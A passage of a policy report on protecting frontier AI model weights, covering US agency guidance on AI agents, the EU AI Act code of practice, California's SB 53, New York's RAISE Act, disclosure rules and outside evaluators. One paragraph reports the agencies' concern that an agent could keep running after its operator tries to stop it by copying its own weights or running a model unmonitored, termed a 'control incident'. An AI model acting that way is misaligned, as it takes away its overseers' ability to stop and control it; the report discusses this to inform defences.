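The ban on remote root access is the most useful of these, because it is specific and an inspector could check it in an afternoon. It would also force a company to automate the repairs that engineers now do by hand. But an ETSI specification is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it, and publishing one doesn't ensure that anyone will inspect datacentres for compliance.

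American agencies added a third document on October 16, 2026, in response to the danger from AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises its ten voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, which are mainly for organisations that train or test agents with little supervision. The agencies recommend minimal permissions, machines that are wiped after one use, and strict allow-lists enforced at a monitored gateway. They single out two ways an agent could keep operating after its operator tries to stop it: copying model weights and running a model where nobody monitors it.

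The agencies distinguish an agent's own misconduct from an ordinary attack. If an agent copied its weights without instructions from anyone, they would call it a "control incident". If a spy tricked the agent into copying them, the theft would count as instructed and fall under ordinary cybersecurity rules. The distinction helps investigators work out what went wrong, but a serving host needs the same defences in both cases.

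### Legal duties

Laws in Europe, California and New York go beyond voluntary advice.

| Law | Duty on weight security | When it applies | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the security chapter of its code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure; signatories of the code also state which attackers they defend against | Duty since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The code lists outside reviews and simulated attacks among the ways to gain assurance |
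| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a policy that covers how they protect unreleased weights | Since January 1, 2026 | No mandatory security audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Closely modelled on California's law | From January 1, 2027 | Oversight by a new state office |

The European code could cause difficulties for Anthropic, which has signed it. Signatories must defend against insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only insiders who can't get access to the systems that process weights. The code doesn't specify how capable an insider signatories must defend against, so European regulators will have to decide whether Anthropic's definition is enough. xAI signed only the code's security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, although it still has to obey the law behind it.

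The code also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But if open-weight models stay a few months behind the frontier, the code could stop requiring a company to protect a model that customers are still using.

California's law requires a developer to describe its protections and then follow them. Developers can be punished for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise cautiously. The fines, up to $1 million per violation, are also small for companies of this size. A developer has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so California might never learn that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model and was using it quietly.

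Anthropic's stock-market listing may do more to make a theft public. Its shares began trading in November 2026, and listed American companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, as the theft of a flagship model surely would be. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure for national security reasons, which could well apply if the thief was a foreign state, and the rule has no effect if nobody notices the theft.

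### Who would inspect the machines?

Guo and Tomlinson recommend automatic records that show whether security controls are working from day to day, because traditional audits are snapshots and AI datacentres change all the time. A serving host inspected in January might be running different software in February. An auditor could use these automatic records to check thousands of hosts, provided the company's own administrators couldn't alter the records.

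Amodei wants a law that requires outside scrutiny. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess their security before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block a model if the risks were unacceptable. Government agencies or licensed organisations would run tests, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

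Evaluators of this kind could learn things that are not in any published report, such as how often engineers bypass two-party control. They would also be additional insiders, so they should be able to see the records and the exceptions but not copy any weights. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic chose to let them in, and without a law it could also decide how much they see.
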